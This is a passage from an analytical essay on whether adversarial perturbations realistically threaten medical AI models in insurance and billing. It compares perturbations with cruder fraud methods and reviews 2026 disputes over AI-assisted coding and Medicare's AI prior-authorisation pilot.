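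Since the truth about a case is often disputed, nobody can reliably tell an attack from a workaround by the edit alone. Slee concludes that rules against attacks will also punish workarounds, and that calling this a security problem adopts the insurer's point of view. Insurers can manipulate the system too. Slee quotes an older survey report on the suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse covered services because many doctors lack the time to appeal.

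Slee particularly disliked the proposal to store a hash of each image at capture, arguing that it would leave doctors less room for judgement. This seems overstated for images, because a dermatologist who distrusts the model can still take another photograph or appeal. The objection is stronger for notes and codes, where doctors exercise judgement in choosing the words.

The two sides also differ over when to act. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues borrow the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers left many problems for users to solve as they arose. Waiting keeps systems flexible and avoids rules based on a wrong guess about the threat, while acting early could prevent harm. Slee replies that waiting makes models look cheaper than they are, because a hospital may compare a model's price with a doctor's salary before anyone has counted the cost of policing the model.

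The article gives arguments for and against delay and suggests some early steps, including the hashes, though Slee reads it as recommending delay. Slee's point about cost still applies to anyone who chooses to wait.

### Why attackers tend to choose cruder methods

Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real attack that needed an indistinguishable change, and they also asked whether attackers would bother with machine learning at all. Many researchers had studied subtle changes to stop signs that would fool a self-driving car, but anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either method takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle.

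In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. NIST's example of 100 fraudulent web pages comes from this study. Attackers had disguised the pages, apparently without computing gradients. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the logo or name.

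The researchers looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain, so they could have missed successful gradient attacks. Such an attack can make a model very confident in its wrong answer, as the white-box attacks on medical images did. The detector would have classified the page as harmless, and it would not have reached the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a different limit: without asking the attacker, they could not prove how a page was made.

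Entrants in a 2021 competition had to disguise ten fraudulent web pages from seven detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries, compared with 608 for the third-place entrant. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-place entrant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, so the estimate that black-box attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries is a poor guide to that effort too.

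Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that calculating an adversarial example costs criminals little compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

Real systems also make it hard for attackers to learn why an attempt failed. Facebook, for example, checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity before a model examines the content of a post, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caused the block. Similarly, a clinic whose claim is refused may not know whether a model, a fixed coding rule or a human reviewer caused the refusal, so it learns little about how to fool the model.

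*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, in this case against software that detects network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds no new evidence, but it shows that researchers still hold the view.

### Five ways to cheat

The table compares a subtle perturbation with four simpler methods. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has measured all five in the same setting.

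| Method | Cost | Skill | What could expose it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting another patient's image | Almost nothing | Very little | Image matching, audits, the patient's other records | One approval per image |
| Editing a written report | A few minutes | Very little, for someone with the right account | Access logs, the report's author, a scan that contradicts it | Direct influence on care or payment |
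| False billing | Low | Knowledge of billing codes | Chart audits, unusual statistics, whistle-blowers | More money on every such claim |
| Ransomware | Moderate | Moderate, since criminals can rent the tools | The hospital knows at once, though the culprits may be abroad | Sometimes millions from one victim |
| Subtle perturbation | High the first time, low afterwards | High, unless software does the work | A hash, the original file, a detector | One wrong output per record, if it works on the installed product |

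For an attacker outside the health system who wants money, ransomware is a much better choice than altering clinical data. In 2024 the head of UnitedHealth told the US Senate that the company had paid a $22 million ransom after criminals used stolen login details to attack its claims-processing business, Change Healthcare. It is hard to see how the criminals could have earned as much by changing predictions on individual scans.

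Someone who wants to harm one patient also has easier options. The treating doctor usually acts on the radiologist's written report, so an intruder with access to edit the report could cause harm by changing its conclusion, without having to fool a model. A log may record the edit, but it may also record the replacement of a scan with a perturbed copy.

The case for perturbing images rather than using simpler methods is strongest in drug trials. A successful drug can be worth billions, a trial may involve only a few hundred patients, and the company handles the images itself. If the company swapped or invented images, an auditor could discover that they didn't match the patients. Perturbed images would still match, and the regulator's algorithm would show the same false improvement every time anyone ran it.

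But a radiologist who compared the scans from before and after treatment would see no improvement. The fraud would work only if the regulator trusted the algorithm over human readers, or if the algorithm measured something too slight for people to judge. The company could also make its results look better by choosing patients likely to do well or leaving out bad data, neither of which requires special software.

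### What happens when checks close the easy routes

One reply, drawn from Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues' account of escalation, is that crude methods are easy only while nobody checks for them, and that better checks could make subtle changes worth the effort. A simple calculation with invented figures helps to test this reply.

A clinic sees 200 moles a year that the insurer's model would refuse to pay to remove. Each removal is worth $300, so $60,000 is at stake. If the insurer discovers cheating, fines and lost business cost the clinic $500,000. The clinic's expected gain is

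$$G = 60{,}000\,s - C - 500{,}000\,p$$

where *s* is the share of refusals that the method turns into approvals, *C* is its yearly cost in dollars and *p* is the chance of discovery in a year.

| Method | *s* | *C* | *p* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's image, no image matching | 95% | $1,000 | 5% | $31,000 |
| Another patient's image, with image matching | 10% | $1,000 | 60% | −$295,000 |
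| Perturbation with the clinic's own software | 60% | $20,000 | 2% | $6,000 |
| Perturbation with a ready-made tool | 60% | $1,000 | 2% | $25,000 |
| A new photograph from a better angle | 30% | $2,000 | 0% | $16,000 |

Swapping pictures is the most profitable method unless images are matched, when it becomes ruinous, as predicted in the reply. Even then, a clinic that would have to write its own attack software gains more by taking more photographs than by writing it, and Finlayson expected many clinicians to accept taking more photographs. Image matching may therefore just move people to the next easiest method.

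The ranking of these methods changes if someone sells a tool that makes perturbations cheaply. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that modern software could fairly easily turn their attack into a commodity. AI agents have since made programming much cheaper, which weakens the argument that such a tool would cost too much to build. With these figures, an attacker gains more from a ready-made tool than from new photographs if the chance of discovery is below 3.8%. A hash made inside the camera could easily raise the chance above that threshold.

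The calculation also leaves out whether subtlety helps an attacker once someone discovers the change. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less visible change may give the attacker better deniability or more time before detection. But a clinic that could explain an odd camera angle, and perhaps a blurry file, would struggle to explain carefully calculated noise. A perturbation may therefore be harder to find than a new photograph but more damaging to the clinic once an investigator finds it.

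### How hospitals use AI to bill in 2026

Clinics and hospitals would have most reason to try subtle methods if insurers had already blocked the simple ones. Recent billing disputes suggest that insurers haven't blocked them. *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes hospitals and doctors using AI to code and bill while insurers use it to review and refuse claims.

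An American hospital usually receives a fixed payment for each stay, based on the group the patient is assigned to. A secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia in a woman who has just given birth, can move the stay into a better-paid group. Some AI tools write notes from the audio of a consultation, and others scan the notes and laboratory results and suggest further diagnoses to bill.

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, a paper for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They compared how often hospitals billed for anaemia after childbirth with how often they gave blood transfusions, a common treatment for serious cases.

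| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, hospitals with the fastest growth | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The insurers see a rise in billing without a matching rise in treatment. The companies that sell the tools reply that AI is correcting years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The table partly supports this, because the fast-growing hospitals started at about half the others' rate. Catching up could explain a rise to about 8%, but it less easily explains the rise beyond that. Transfusions are also an imperfect measure of treatment, since doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron.

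An insurer's audit gives more direct evidence. The insurer reviewed maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of stays with the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. But the insurer had a financial interest in that result and had chosen one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

In September 2026 the insurers' association estimated that the increase in complex diagnoses had cost its members $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that secondary diagnoses accounted for about 70% of that amount, and that the association thinks AI is well suited to finding them because some depend on a single laboratory value. Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026) reports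 that one of the association's vice presidents considers "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely than correct coding.

None of this proves fraud, or even that AI caused the increase. DHInsights calls the link suggestive but not definitive, and Wennberg and colleagues say they did not set out to judge hospitals' intentions. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to older and sicker patients and to simpler cases moving out of hospital. It also accuses insurers of "downcoding", in which software reduces a payment without anyone reviewing the medical record.

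Even so, the dispute shows that a hospital can raise its income without perturbing any data. It can leave the true haemoglobin result in the record and bill for a diagnosis that the result arguably supports. If an insurer objects, the hospital can defend the diagnosis as a medical judgement, which it couldn't do for a falsified result.

Both sides expect the contest to grow. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of health insurers in a survey by the consultancy PwC put doctors' and hospitals' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising costs. CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its head expects AI to "turbocharge" billing before it saves money (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

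Billing software could also end up attacking insurers' models without anyone intending it. A large hospital may send 100,000 claims a year and learn which ones the insurer pays. If its software adjusts codes and wording to win more approvals, every claim serves as a query to the insurer's system. The hospital gets far more feedback than a clinic with a few hundred mole pictures, though the feedback arrives slowly and mixes the effects of many checks. The changes wouldn't have to be imperceptible, because the resulting claims would only have to look plausible to a reviewer.

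### Whether a fooled model changes a payment

In prior authorisation, a doctor must get approval before treatment, so a model's output can affect both payment and care. Since January 2026, a Medicare pilot called WISeR has tested AI-assisted prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that private companies review the requests and that their pay depends on requests that don't end in a paid claim. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

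The pilot has changed what doctors do. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study of its first six months. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. The data included patients outside Medicare, whom the pilot doesn't cover, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. Some of the fall may have come from doctors who no longer requested authorization.

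The rule on clinician review covers denials, so a false approval caused by a doctor's altered request might get less human attention than a false refusal. Similarly, when screening software wrongly finds nothing, it closes the case. Medicare's contractors can still find the problem if they review the claim after payment. The reviewing company also has a financial reason to look for doubtful requests, since it earns nothing when a request is approved and Medicare pays the claim.

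The company itself has no use for perturbations because it controls the software and can make it stricter, which is the kind of manipulation Slee thought the *Science* article neglected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government and obtained records that describe delays, denials and reports of harm to patients (Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). Hanson adds that CMS had challenged four of the six companies within three months over problems such as backlogs and questionable patterns of denials.

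*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous". Doctors who believe software is wrongly refusing their patients have a motive to find wording that gets past it, and they may well see that as a workaround. It is unclear whether any insurer approves claims by running a model on the submitted scans themselves, so the mole scenario may still lack a real target.

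### The record of real incidents

As of December 2026, no public news report, court case or incident record appears to confirm that anyone has used an adversarial perturbation against a medical model in real use. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in all fields. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides for a later talk, Apruzzese reported finding no evidence in the database that any real incident stemmed from adversarial examples.

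Court records contain allegations of false medical coding, including against insurers. Private insurers that run Medicare plans receive more money for sicker members, so they gain by adding diagnoses. The American Hospital Association (AHA) points to a 2025 report by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to such plans. It also cites Aetna's $117.7 million settlement in March 2026 and a lawsuit by Massachusetts against UnitedHealthcare in May. AHA has an interest in blaming insurers, and neither a settlement nor a lawsuit proves the allegations. The cases concern diagnosis codes, and nothing in AHA's account suggests that anyone calculated a change to fool a model.

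How much the lack of confirmed perturbations tells us depends on how often such an attack would become public. If *N* attacks have happened and each independently has a probability *d* of becoming public, the chance that none has done so is

$$P = (1-d)^N$$

If one attack in ten became public, the chance that none of 30 attacks would do so is only about 4%, so the absence of public cases would be good evidence that there had been fewer than 30. If only one in a hundred became public, that chance would be 74%, and it would take about 300 attacks to bring it down to 5%.

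The chance of detecting an attack that uses perturbations is probably low. A hospital that finds a wrong prediction will usually blame the software, and without the original file it can't check whether the data was changed. An insurer that pays a false claim may never find out. Victims of ransomware, by contrast, know they have been attacked because the criminals have to ask for money. The public record therefore exaggerates how much more common ransomware is, but ransomware is probably still the more common of the two.

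The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence against the possibility that a few clinics are altering borderline images, but it is better evidence against frequent attacks that cause obvious harm, since deaths and large losses tend to bring investigations.

An insurer could learn more from its own archive than from the news. It could run a detector on the images that clinics have submitted over several years and check whether the suspicious ones come mainly from clinics that profited from the model's answers. If the detector reliably found perturbations planted as a test, but found no others among 100,000 real submissions, that would be much stronger evidence against such manipulation than a search of court records that found no cases.
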